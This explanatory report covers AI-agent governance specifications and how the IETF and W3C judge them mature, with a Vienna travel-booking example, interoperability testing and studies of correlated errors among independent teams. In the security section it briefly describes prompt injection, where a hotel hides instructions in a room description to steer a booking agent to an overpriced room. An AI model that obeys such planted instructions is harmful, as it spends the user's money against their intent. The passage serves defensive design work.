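# What makes a technical agent-governance specification trustworthy enough to standardize

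## What are agent-governance specifications, and what does standardizing one mean?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation. An agent-governance specification is a technical document that defines how agents connect to tools, what permission they need or what record they leave, so that other people can control or check them. A tool protocol is the message format and rules an agent uses to find and call outside software. An agent permission is a machine-readable grant that specifies which actions an agent may take, for whom, and within what limits. An audit log records an agent's actions so that someone else can check them later.

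One reason to write such specifications is to avoid duplicate work. If 50 agent makers each want to reach 200 tools, private arrangements could take 10,000 separate connectors. With one shared protocol, each party builds its own side once, for a total of 250 implementations. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) likewise describes the aim of common agent protocols as sparing businesses custom work. Another reason is to help people outside the project control and check agents. Banks, courts and employers usually have no part in building an agent, and they can verify its permission or read its log only if they know the format.

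### One trip, three specifications

For example, a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel in Vienna and lets it spend up to 600 euros. The agent finds a flight for 340 euros and a hotel for 220, and books both through a booking tool. Two days later the traveller writes "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the agent does so. A month after that, the hotel disputes the refund, and everyone involved wants to see what happened.

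Engineers already reason with cases like this. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) describes an AI travel agent that compares fares at two airlines and books on the user's behalf. The cancellation comes from the minutes of a July meeting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols.

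The tool protocol governs the exchange between the agent and the booking tool. The agent first requests and receives a list of the tool's operations (search, book, cancel) and the inputs each one needs. It then sends a call with the dates, passenger and price, and the tool returns a booking number or an error. The list matters because, as Rosenberg and Jennings point out, an agent acting for a user may not know an airline's interface in advance and has to learn how to use it properly.

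Cancelling only the hotel is harder than it looks because the message has to identify the hotel booking, reach the right company and leave the flight alone. Suresh Krishnan, Dapeng Liu and Cullen Jennings argued at the IETF meeting that existing ways of carrying messages do not address this. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, treats each request independently, and WebSocket, which holds a connection open, cannot close only part of an exchange. A later talk at the meeting proposed that a protocol should also manage an agent's context, the information that ties the parts of a job together. Mark Nottingham asked why that would be better than leaving it to the programs at either end. The same question applies to the Vienna cancellation, since a "cancel" call with the hotel's booking number would be enough. The case for adding protocol features is stronger when several agents at different companies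 are partway through a shared job.

The traveller's 600-euro limit is part of the permission. Many permission proposals build on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. The service receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request, and the token's "scope" lists what the holder may do. A 2026 proposal for agent work, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, anticipates scopes tied to the specific operations the user has allowed. Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish this arrangement, in which the traveller authorises the agent directly, from one in which the travel company uses its own account with the airline. With the company's account, the airline may not know the traveller's limit, so the company has to enforce it.

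Heather Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a consultant's guide to the competing proposals, divides the work of a permission system into several functions. For the trip, the system must represent the mission, which is to book a flight and a hotel for this traveller for under 600 euros. It must also establish which software is making the request, supply the facts relevant to the decision (such as the 560 euros already spent), and settle who decides whether the next action may go ahead. The spending limit alone requires someone to decide whether it includes taxes and cancellation fees and whether a refund restores the allowance. Somebody also has to keep the running total, because a booking tool that has records only of its own orders cannot add in the train ticket that the agent buys elsewhere.

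In the refund dispute, a useful audit-log entry for the cancellation would give the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the instruction it received, the call it made and the tool's response. "Cancellation failed" would be too little. A post on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts agent software and protocols, describes an agent asked to cancel an order and issue a refund, where the order service might be down or the customer might have no right to cancel. A different party would be responsible for each failure. An audit-log specification therefore defines which events need an entry and what each entry contains. It may also define who can read the log and how a reader can detect later changes to it.

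A more detailed record of an agent's instructions can expose private information unnecessarily. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of a flight search whose instructions reveal a medical condition and a job interview that the traveller's employer does not know about. A full record would contain all of this information, though nobody who handles the booking needs all of it.

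### Requirements, conformance and approval

A specification's normative requirements are the statements that an implementation must satisfy to conform. Authors usually mark them with fixed words. MUST leaves no choice, as in "The tool MUST reject a booking that would take the total above the limit." SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, as in "The agent SHOULD ask before it pays a cancellation fee." MAY marks an option. Examples and explanations help the reader but are not binding.

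A conformance test checks one implementation against the requirements. For the spending limit, a tester could send the tool a booking for 601 euros and check that the tool rejects it. Interoperability means that different implementations work together. For example, one company's agent can complete a booking through another company's tool, even though the two teams worked only from the specification. Neither property guarantees the other. If the specification leaves the price format open, a conforming agent may send "600.00" to a conforming tool that expects 60000 cents. Two programs may also work together while both ignore the limit.

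A specification becomes a standard when a recognised body approves it through its published process. Until then it is a proposal, even if it looks official. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form of working document. According to the notice on Rosenberg and Jennings' draft, such documents are valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress".

A de facto standard gets its standing from use. The leading example among agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. When the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, it called MCP "the universal standard protocol" for this purpose. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) similarly calls the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which agents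 pass tasks to one another, a "production-ready open standard" and cites its supporters, its place in the large cloud platforms and its use in business. These facts about adoption matter a good deal to a company deciding what to build, but a reader who sees the word "standard" may also assume a process of review and approval, which adoption figures do not show.

### Who is writing agent specifications

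The bodies at work at the end of 2026 differ in what they produce and in who has a say.

- The IETF develops internet protocols through an open, documented process and publishes the results free of charge. Its OAuth group and its WIMSE group, which works on how running programs prove their identity, both deal with agents. Flanagan lists WIMSE's AI Identity Management System (AIMS) and a proposal by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, AAuth, that would extend OAuth. Two further efforts began as "birds of a feather" sessions, meetings that test whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group. One is agentproto, on communication between agents, where a non-binding vote in July favoured forming a group but rejected its proposed scope. The other is AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), whose November agenda at the IETF included the difference between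 logging and auditing.
- The OpenID Foundation maintains standards for login and digital identity. It has taken in a proposal by Dick Hardt that is also named AAuth, although Hardt's work and the Rosenberg and White draft are separate designs.
- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web. It also hosts community groups, which anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group was meeting by November 2025, as the mailing-list archive W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) records.
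- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, much of it voluntary, and it runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative.
- ISO and IEC, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, jointly publish international standards for information technology, on which national standards bodies vote.
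- Open-source foundations give code and specifications a shared legal home and rules for running the project. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted MCP since December 2025, a year after Anthropic introduced it, and took in A2A in August 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Its blog also covers protocols for agents that shop and pay (UCP, AP2 and x402) and the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, a format for recording human approvals and overrides.

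Other organisations are also working on AI. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists IEEE, OASIS and the ITU-T, and the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* adds 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. Flanagan found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than the number of groups would suggest. Work on agent permissions seems to overlap more, as the two AAuths show.

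### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

One of these bodies might have to decide whether a permission specification for trips like the one to Vienna is trustworthy enough to approve. "Trustworthy" can mean that the text is clear, that the design is secure, or that the rules work in practice.

A specification is clear if separate teams working only from its text build software that behaves the same way. Suppose the specification contains the sentence "The total price of bookings MUST NOT exceed the limit." The traveller has cancelled the hotel, received 220 euros back and now wants a different hotel for 200. One team counts only the bookings that still stand, so 260 euros remain and its software makes the booking. Another team counts everything the agent has ever booked, so 40 euros remain and its software refuses. Both readings fit the sentence, and its authors may never have noticed the ambiguity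 because they knew what they meant.

A specification is secure if its design withstands the attacks in its threat model, which lists the attackers, their powers and the harms the specification is meant to prevent. A clear specification can still be insecure. If it describes a token that works for whoever holds it, every team will build the same weakness. Their systems will work together, but a thief who copies the token could spend the traveller's 600 euros. A hotel could also exploit the agent without stealing the token, by hiding instructions to the AI model in its room description that steer the agent to an overpriced room. A room for 250 euros would still pass the check on the limit. Rosenberg and Jennings list this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among the matters that agent protocols must deal with. Cullen Jennings, who wants the work done at the IETF partly because of its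 rigour on security, conceded at the July meeting that some of the proposed uses may not be solvable with reasonable security today.

Effectiveness means that following the specification produces the control or accountability that its authors promise. A specification can fail at this even without an attacker. For example, the agent may misread the traveller's message and cancel the flight. If the agent's permission covers cancellations, the tool will accept a correctly formed request and the log will record it accurately, but the traveller will still lose the flight. Requiring a human's approval before each important step can help, depending on how people respond to the requests. The IETF blog post *Agentic AI communications* (2026), which uses a restaurant booking as its example, raises the problem of "prompt fatigue", where users who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading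 them.

Audit logs are meant to provide accountability. Naveed Ihsanullah told the IETF meeting that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent's actions. The credentials under discussion there identify a program while it runs, and they expire. Even if every line of a clear, tamper-proof log named such a credential, the traveller might still have no company to pursue for the refund.

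A specification's effectiveness also depends on what it was meant to do. In a related field, the IETF's AI Preferences group is specifying a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. As Flanagan explains, the group does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone follows them. The specification could therefore fully succeed in letting publishers express their preferences and still disappoint a publisher who expected control, without being flawed.

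A spending limit can also be effective even though its specification is unclear. A travel company may run a limit that serves its own customers well, based on a document too vague for anyone else to follow. That vagueness is tolerable inside one company, but it is a good reason not to standardize the document as it stands. Security and effectiveness are more closely tied, because a limit that thieves can get around controls very little once they target it, but a secure design can still be useless to the traveller.

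Each property needs different evidence. Separate teams who build from the text alone will expose many of its ambiguities. Skilled people can find weaknesses in the design by trying to break it, and these weaknesses may go unnoticed through any number of successful bookings. Whether the traveller ends up with real control over the agent depends on what users, hotels and agent companies do once the rules are in force, including those that would rather not follow the rules.

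## What must a specification show before the IETF or W3C calls it mature?

The IETF and W3C take a specification through a series of named stages, each requiring different evidence. An agent specification can become an IETF standard before anyone has implemented it, but W3C normally expects to see working implementations first.

### From Internet-Draft to Internet Standard

The IETF's rules go back to RFC 2026, which Scott Bradner wrote in 1996. The IETF publishes its finished documents in the RFC ("Request for Comments") series. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft replacement that combines those rules with their later amendments.

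Work at the IETF starts with an Internet-Draft, which has no formal status. Rosenberg and Jennings' framework for agent protocols is an Internet-Draft, so its presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF agrees with it.

The next step is usually a working group, which the IETF's leadership charters to work on a particular topic. The group may adopt a draft as its starting point and revise it until there is consensus, which is different from a majority vote. According to the minutes of a July meeting on the process rules (IETF, 2026), Colin Perkins said that even a 99% majority cannot override a valid technical objection that the group has not resolved.

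When the working group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which Salz and Bradner describe as the IETF's standards approval board. Its members are the IETF chair and the area directors, who each manage a field such as routing. The IESG announces a "last call" to the whole IETF, a final period in which anyone may comment. This lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. The IESG can also commission an independent technical review, particularly if it considers the specification extremely important. It then decides whether the text is good enough, and it may approve the document at a different level from the one requested or send it back. Salz and Bradner warn that meeting the criteria carries "no algorithmic guarantee" of approval.

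A specification that passes becomes a Proposed Standard. Despite the name, this is an approved standard, and many specifications in everyday use have never gone further. OAuth 2.0, for example, has been a Proposed Standard since 2012.

An IETF Proposed Standard should be stable, with its known design choices settled. It needs significant community review and enough interest to seem valuable. It should have no known technical omissions, although the IETF occasionally publishes a specification with known limitations if the document states them prominently. The IETF usually doesn't require evidence that anyone has implemented or run the specification, but such experience is "highly desirable" and a strong argument for approval.

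The IESG may require implementation or operational experience for a specification that materially affects the core internet protocols, or whose behaviour may have a significant operational impact on the internet. A tool protocol that generated huge volumes of agent traffic might meet the second condition. A format for the Vienna traveller's spending limit probably would not, because an agent that overspends by 200 euros does no damage to the network. The rule is meant to protect the internet's operation, while agent permissions mostly put people's money and privacy at risk. The IESG could still reject a permission format that it found technically weak, but it would have little basis for doing so under the rule on prior experience.

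After at least six months as a Proposed Standard, a specification can become an Internet Standard, the top level. The request has to explain how the specification meets four tests:

1. At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
2. There are no errata (reported errors in the published text) that would cause a new implementation to fail to work with the deployed ones.
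3. The specification has no unused features that greatly increase the complexity of implementing it.
4. If implementers need patented or otherwise controlled technology, the implementations must show at least two independent, separate and successful uses of the licensing process.

In the Vienna example, the specification leaves the price format open. If someone reports this ambiguity as an erratum, it should hold up promotion until the authors fix the text. The third test would apply to, say, elaborate rules for dividing one spending limit among several agents, if no product used them. The fourth test checks that a newcomer can get a licence, because even a clear specification is of little use to a company that cannot legally implement it.

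The IESG reviews the errata and then holds another last call of at least four weeks. Most of the evidence for the four tests concerns the clarity of the text and its use in practice, and none of them requires that anybody has tried to break the design. The IETF addresses security mainly through the earlier reviews and the security considerations section it expects in every RFC.

### Why few specifications reach the top

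The IETF used to have three maturity levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and full Standard. For Draft Standard, RFC 2026 required a written report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together. To become a full Standard, a specification then had to be widely deployed. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011) merged the upper two levels in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410). They observed that the "vast majority" of standards-track documents never left the first level and that very few had advanced in the previous decade.

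The rules had also required an annual review of documents that remained below the highest maturity level. These reviews had not been taking place, and Housley and colleagues dropped the requirement because their absence had done no visible harm. They dropped the compulsory interoperability report too, reasoning that deployment and use are enough to show that implementations work together.

That last change saved work but lost some information. A good report shows which features the testers tried and which failed. Widespread use shows that a protocol works for what most people do with it, which may be a small part of the specification. If every travel company implements the spending limit and nobody tries the refund rule, deployment figures will not reveal any problem with refunds.

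Promotion remained uncommon after the merger. In RFC 7127 (2014), Olaf Kolkman, Scott Bradner and Sean Turner described how this had changed the Proposed Standard. As fewer specifications advanced, the IESG had started to treat this first level as its last chance to ensure quality, and its reviews became stricter. RFC 2026 had advised implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature and to keep them out of environments sensitive to disruption. RFC 7127 replaced that advice with a statement that Proposed Standards are good enough to deploy on the internet.

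This probably discourages promotion further. If a specification has already passed a strict review and companies already sell products based on it, the top label brings them little, and somebody still has to collect the evidence, deal with the errata and see the request through. The lack of an Internet Standard label is therefore weak evidence against a specification. A Proposed Standard label is good evidence of review, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether anyone has implemented the specification.

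An Internet-Draft may include an "Implementation Status" section, which Yaron Sheffer and Adrian Farrel described in RFC 7942 in 2016. It lists known implementations, with details such as who wrote each one, how much of the specification it covers and what the developers learned. Working groups can then give more weight to drafts with running code. However, the section is optional, the IETF does not verify the entries, and the editors remove it before publishing the RFC because it would soon be out of date. Anyone assessing a finished RFC therefore has to look for it in the last draft.

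### The 2026 rewrite of the IETF process

More than 20 RFCs have amended RFC 2026 and its companion on working groups, RFC 2418. An IETF working group is merging them all into two documents, according to its charter, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. Salz and Bradner's draft, draft-ietf-procon-2026bis, will replace RFC 2026.

The rewrite is mostly tidying. The charter permits narrow updates, and the IETF minutes from November 2025 list new process changes as out of scope. The draft keeps the four tests from 2011 and the rule that a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, so it will not make the entry level stricter in time for the agent specifications.

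The group had planned to send the draft to the IESG in June 2026. Instead, the IETF document tracker listed version 11, dated 1 July, as still in the working group's own last call. At the meeting on 23 July, participants agreed on several more edits. According to the IETF minutes, one was to specify that the IESG determines whether an IETF last call has produced consensus, which the draft had not made clear. The editors were to publish a revised version, but none had appeared on the IETF mailing list by 17 September, when RFC 2026 and its amendments were still in force.

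### W3C's route to a Recommendation

W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. A working group writes the text, and W3C's staff, known as the Team, check that the group has met the requirements. The Advisory Committee, in which each member organisation has a representative, reviews the specification before final approval.

The first stage is the Working Draft. The first public version needs the working group's decision and the Team's approval, and it gives members an opportunity to exclude patents from W3C's royalty-free licensing terms. The group can publish later drafts without the Team's approval. W3C's *Organize a Technical Report Transition (2025 Process)*, a guide for working groups, recommends a new draft whenever significant changes would benefit from outside review. If six months pass without such changes, the group should publish a draft anyway and explain the lack of progress.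 A Working Draft can carry the W3C logo even if the group has not reached consensus on its contents.

The second stage, Candidate Recommendation, requires "wide review". The W3C guide's criteria include whether the group writing the specification invited public comment, whether groups that depend on the specification have read it, and whether implementers looked at it early. They also include horizontal review, in which specialist groups each check specifications from across W3C for one concern, such as accessibility, internationalisation, privacy or security. If a specialist group marks an issue as needing resolution, the group writing the specification must show that the specialists have acknowledged or closed it, depending on the stage. In the Vienna example, the privacy reviewers might object to a permission format that sends the traveller's full instructions to every hotel.

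At the Candidate Recommendation (CR) stage, the W3C working group must explain how it will demonstrate adequate implementation experience, a plan known at W3C as the "CR exit criteria". The public gets at least 28 days to comment. The group may also mark features as "at risk", which lets it remove them later without publishing another Candidate Recommendation, for example if implementers find them too difficult or not worth building.

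A current example is WebTransport, which lets web applications and servers exchange data with little delay. According to CADE's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation*, WebTransport had to remain a Candidate Recommendation until at least 30 October 2026 while implementers demonstrated interoperable support.

### What counts as implementation experience at W3C

W3C has no fixed pass mark for implementations. In draft wording from 2013, Stephen Zilles gave the purpose as showing that a specification is clear, complete and interesting enough for several independent teams to implement each feature. His draft asked:

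- whether software implements each feature, and how the group can demonstrate this, for example with public tests
- whether there are several interoperable implementations of each feature
- whether independent implementers created them
- whether they are in public use.

Charles McCathie Nevile added a question about experience at all levels of a specification's "ecosystem", including the people who create, publish and consume content. The adopted Process includes very similar questions. For an agent permission, that would mean experience from the company that issues the permission, the agent that carries it and the hotel that checks it. Two teams that both built only the issuing side would leave most of the system untested.

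Under the current guide, the group also chooses whether to show two complete implementations or to show that each feature works in at least two programs. Suppose a permission specification has a spending limit, an expiry date and a refund rule. One program implements the limit and the expiry date, another the expiry date and the refund rule, and a third the limit and the refund rule. Every feature has two implementations, but no program contains all three, so nobody has tested how they work together, for example whether a refund that arrives after the expiry date restores part of the spending limit. Two complete implementations would be much stronger evidence, particularly for permissions, because one rule often changes the effect of another.

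According to the guide, if an optional feature affects interoperability, the Team generally expects the same kind of evidence as for a mandatory feature. Otherwise, less testing may be enough.

*Updates to specification*, a 2020 mailing-list exchange, confirmed that W3C normally looks for two independent, interoperable implementations but does not strictly require them. It also mentioned that implementation reports vary in quality and detail from one group to another. Differences over what an "implementation" is have led to Formal Objections, the strongest form of disagreement in W3C's process, according to *Implementation*, a W3C wiki page from a 2024 project on the subject.

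*ISSUE-180* (Anderson, 2017) proposed that a specification should need evidence of likely broad adoption as well as good text and interoperable software. That would stop W3C from approving well-made specifications that hardly anyone wants, but it would also make approval depend more on the plans of a few large companies, since they can often decide whether a web feature spreads.

For a specification to reach Recommendation, the group must provide a final implementation report or argue that the Team should approve the specification without one. The group must also have formally addressed the issues reviewers raised. The Team must withhold approval if the group has missed any process requirement or a Formal Objection remains unresolved.

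### What the 2025 Process changed

Until August 2025 there was another stage, Proposed Recommendation, between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation, mainly for the Advisory Committee's review. The new Process, which took effect on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025), removed the stage and moved the review to Candidate Recommendation. Daoust (2025), W3C's director for process, called this the main change and a simplification in the talk *Process 2025*.

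The evidence required for a Recommendation is the same as before. Working groups must still show implementation experience, complete the wide review and address all the issues before they can advance. In W3C's *Call for wide review* (2025), Elika Etemad explained that the change "maintains the qualifications for Recommendation while reducing administrative steps". The trade site PPC Land, in *w3c streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, reported that working groups had complained that the old stage caused delays and produced little useful review.

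The 2025 Process also added a formal phase for refining a working group's charter before members review it, to find objections to the group's scope early. This phase may affect agent specifications sooner than the change to the later stages, because the AI Agent Protocol Community Group cannot publish a Recommendation itself. Its work would first need a working group with an approved charter. Further changes are likely, as Daoust told members that the Advisory Board was prioritizing broader reform of the process.

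### Do formal stages certify outdated text?

Anne van Kesteren, a long-time editor of web specifications, thinks W3C's process rewards the wrong thing. In *W3C TPAC* (2012), he argued that the text people call "more stable" is usually just a version with known bugs. His example was the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface through which programs read and change a web page. W3C's latest Recommendation for its core was DOM Level 3 Core, but browser developers were working from the newer DOM Standard, which corrected the behaviour of one function, added another and replaced an old way of detecting changes to a page. He called the official version "useless" for anyone who wanted interoperable browsers.

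He edited the newer text, so he had a stake, but his example is a good one. A developer who followed the approved document faithfully would have built software that did not match the web as it was. In 2019 W3C largely accepted this point for HTML and the DOM. It agreed that WHATWG, a group founded by browser developers, would develop both as continuously revised "living standards" and that W3C would endorse snapshots of them.

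For its other specifications, W3C has made Recommendations easier to correct. Under the rules in the W3C guide, a group can publish proposed corrections alongside the approved text and incorporate them after wide review and a formal W3C decision. It can add new features in the same way, but only if W3C approved the Recommendation as one that could accept them. If nobody responds to a request for an update within 90 days, the person who made it can raise the matter publicly with W3C's staff. The IETF is stricter. It collects errata for its published texts, but a new version of an Internet Standard has to go through the whole process as if it were a new specification.

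A fixed text is also useful because contracts, regulators and courts need to refer to wording that will not change, and companies want to know which version their patent commitments cover. In the Vienna dispute, the hotel and the traveller would need the definition of "limit" that applied on the day of the booking, even if a later version had improved it. Van Kesteren's complaint that the process suits lawyers is partly right, but lawyers will often have to read agent permissions and audit logs. Dated versions with quick, visible corrections would serve both groups better than either a frozen document or one that changes without notice. It makes sense for a buyer to check the approval date and the list of known errors as well as the stage.

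The table sets out the requirements at the IETF's two levels and at W3C's last two stages.

| Level | Required | Only encouraged | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF Proposed Standard | Stable text, settled design choices, significant review and community interest; no known omissions unless the document states them; a last call | Implementation and operational experience, unless the IESG asks for it; an Implementation Status section in the draft | The IESG, after comments from anyone |
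| IETF Internet Standard | Two independent interoperating implementations in wide and successful use; no errata that break interoperation; no unused features that add great complexity; proven licensing where needed; at least six months as a Proposed Standard | A formal interoperability report | The IESG, after a last call of at least four weeks |
| W3C Candidate Recommendation | Wide review, including horizontal review; a plan for showing implementation experience; at least 28 days for comments | Information about existing implementations; a longer comment period for complex documents | The working group and the Team |
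| W3C Recommendation | Adequate implementation experience, or a case for an exception that the Team accepts; a formal response to all issues; no unresolved Formal Objections | A report of any changes in the group's requirements or in its dependencies on other groups | The working group and the Team, with a review by the Advisory Committee |

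## What do several interoperable implementations prove?

The IETF's highest standards level and W3C's usual route to a Recommendation both rely on independent implementations, which different teams write from the specification without sharing code. If a sentence in the specification can be read two ways, the teams' programs may behave differently, and running them together can reveal the ambiguity.

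In the Vienna example, one team's software leaves the traveller 260 euros after the hotel refund and another's leaves 40. Suppose the first team built the agent and the second built the booking tool. The agent tries to book the new hotel for 200 euros, and the tool refuses. When the teams compare notes, they find that both followed the specification, so its authors have to fix the sentence. But this only happens if somebody tests a cancellation followed by a new booking.

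Programs can also work together despite an error in their specification. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a contradiction in the 1981 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. A diagram showed one reply to a connection request, and an example nine pages later showed a different one. Implementers followed the example, and the IETF corrected the diagram only in 1989.

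Implementations may work together because their developers talked to each other or copied a program that works. Basin and colleagues note that protocol groups update their reference implementation (a sample program that accompanies the specification) more often than the text, so the program often becomes the real specification. A newcomer who adjusts their software until it works with the reference implementation has shown that it matches that program, but not that the text is clear. Interoperability is better evidence of a clear text if the second team doesn't read the first team's code and writes down every question it has to ask.

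### How developers test interoperability

QUIC, a transport protocol for the web that the IETF standardized in 2021, is one of the best-documented cases. According to *Observing the Evolution of QUIC Implementations* (2018), teams developed more than a dozen independent implementations while the IETF was still drafting the protocol. The QUIC working group held regular interoperability tests, which helped identify ambiguities in the drafts.

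At these interop events, developers connect their programs in pairs and enter the results in a matrix. One from a hackathon at the IETF's hundredth meeting in 2017 covers 11 clients and 11 servers. Letters in each cell show whether the pair completed the opening handshake, exchanged data and closed the connection properly. Of the 121 cells, 69 contain a result, and only 20 of those show all three steps. A matrix like this helps to locate faults. If one server fails with every client, the server is probably wrong, but if half the clients fail with half the servers, the specification may be open to two readings.

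The number of pairs to test grows roughly with the square of the number of programs, so testing by hand soon becomes impractical. According to the IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020), manual testing also limited how many features and network conditions developers could cover. The QUIC interop runner automates this testing. Each team packages its program in a standard container, and the runner connects two containers through a simulated network, runs a set of tests and publishes the results. In September 2020 it covered 13 implementations, of which 11 could act as clients and 12 as servers, giving 132 combinations. *Automating QUIC interoperability testing* (Seemann and Iyengar, 2020) reported that ten implementations were using the runner during development.

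Because the tests run continuously, they also catch programs that stop working with the others. The libp2p project, which maintains networking libraries for peer-to-peer software, publishes daily results for its own implementations. Its *Implementation Status* lists 2,288 passes in 2,350 tests for one day.

Browser makers use a shared test suite called Web Platform Tests. Each test compares a browser's behaviour with an expected result, so the browsers don't need to connect to each other. These are technically conformance tests, but if every browser passes, a web developer can expect the feature to work the same way in all of them. Each year the Interop project, whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, selects features to improve. According to WebKit's *Interop 2025*, the share of selected tests that passed in all the browsers rose from 29% to 97% during 2025.

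That result covers a favourable selection of features. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) says the project considers only those that have good test coverage and are well defined in a sufficiently stable standard. Much of the improvement, such as the rise in Safari's score from 43 to 99, seems to have come from adding features that browsers lacked and fixing ones they had built badly. A low pass rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a specification is unclear.

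A shared test suite can also hide an ambiguity. Whoever writes the test for the refund rule has to decide whether 260 or 40 euros remain, and every later implementer will adjust their software to match. The programs will then agree, but the specification will remain ambiguous unless somebody corrects it too.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The case for several implementations is strongest if the teams' errors are independent, meaning that one team's mistake doesn't make another team more likely to make the same one. In the 1980s, engineers relied on this assumption for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly.

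Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

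Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults that the researchers had identified involved programs from both universities.

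In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two arrangements. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification, since researchers had already corrected the text during an earlier experiment. So separate teams can make the same mistake even when the text is clear, because part of the task is difficult, and an interoperability test would show their programs agreeing.

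Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment, arguing that the problem was small and the development process too casual. In their own later experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) investigated this pattern further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

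Knight and Leveson's reply also cited a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. That study, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part, also found that failures were not independent. All these experiments used students, and Knight and Leveson's programs and the UCLA team's were small, so the results may not carry over fully to large systems.

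The critics' specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's was short and described only what the program had to do. Prescribing the method removes some ambiguity but makes the programs more alike, and any error in the method will appear in all of them. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers could not simply assume that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently. Separate versions were still useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three.

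### How correlation weakens the evidence

Suppose a clause has two possible readings, and each team has a probability p = 0.1 of choosing the wrong one. If the teams' errors are independent, both misread the clause with probability p², or 1%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the probability is

p² + ρp(1−p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The extra term is the covariance of the two errors, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. Correlation also makes disagreement less likely. Exactly one team misreads the clause in 18% of cases if the errors are independent, but in only 9% if they correlate at 0.5. The programs also agree when both teams read the clause correctly, which leaves the ambiguity for a later implementer to find.

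For more than two teams, the result depends on where the correlation comes from. The table assumes that half the time all the teams take their reading from a common source, such as a textbook, which is wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise each team decides independently.

| Teams | They disagree: independent | They disagree: correlated | All misread: independent | All misread: correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
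| 2 | 18% | 9% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 72% | 36% | almost 0% | 5.0% |

Requiring two teams is therefore a fairly low bar, even if they are independent. Twelve correlated teams are less likely to expose the ambiguity than five independent ones, and adding more teams barely reduces the risk that everyone makes the same mistake. A standards body usually doesn't know how correlated the teams are, so it should look at how they worked as well as how many there were.

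### Several products, one library

Web SQL, a proposed way for web pages to store data in a database inside the browser, is an example of implementations that were not independent. W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) records that work stopped because all the interested implementers had used the same database library, SQLite. The specification left the exact form of SQL, the language for querying the database, to a future version. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, the last version required browsers to support whatever SQLite 3.6.19 supported. Different browsers could therefore run the same query successfully without showing that anyone could build the feature from the specification alone.

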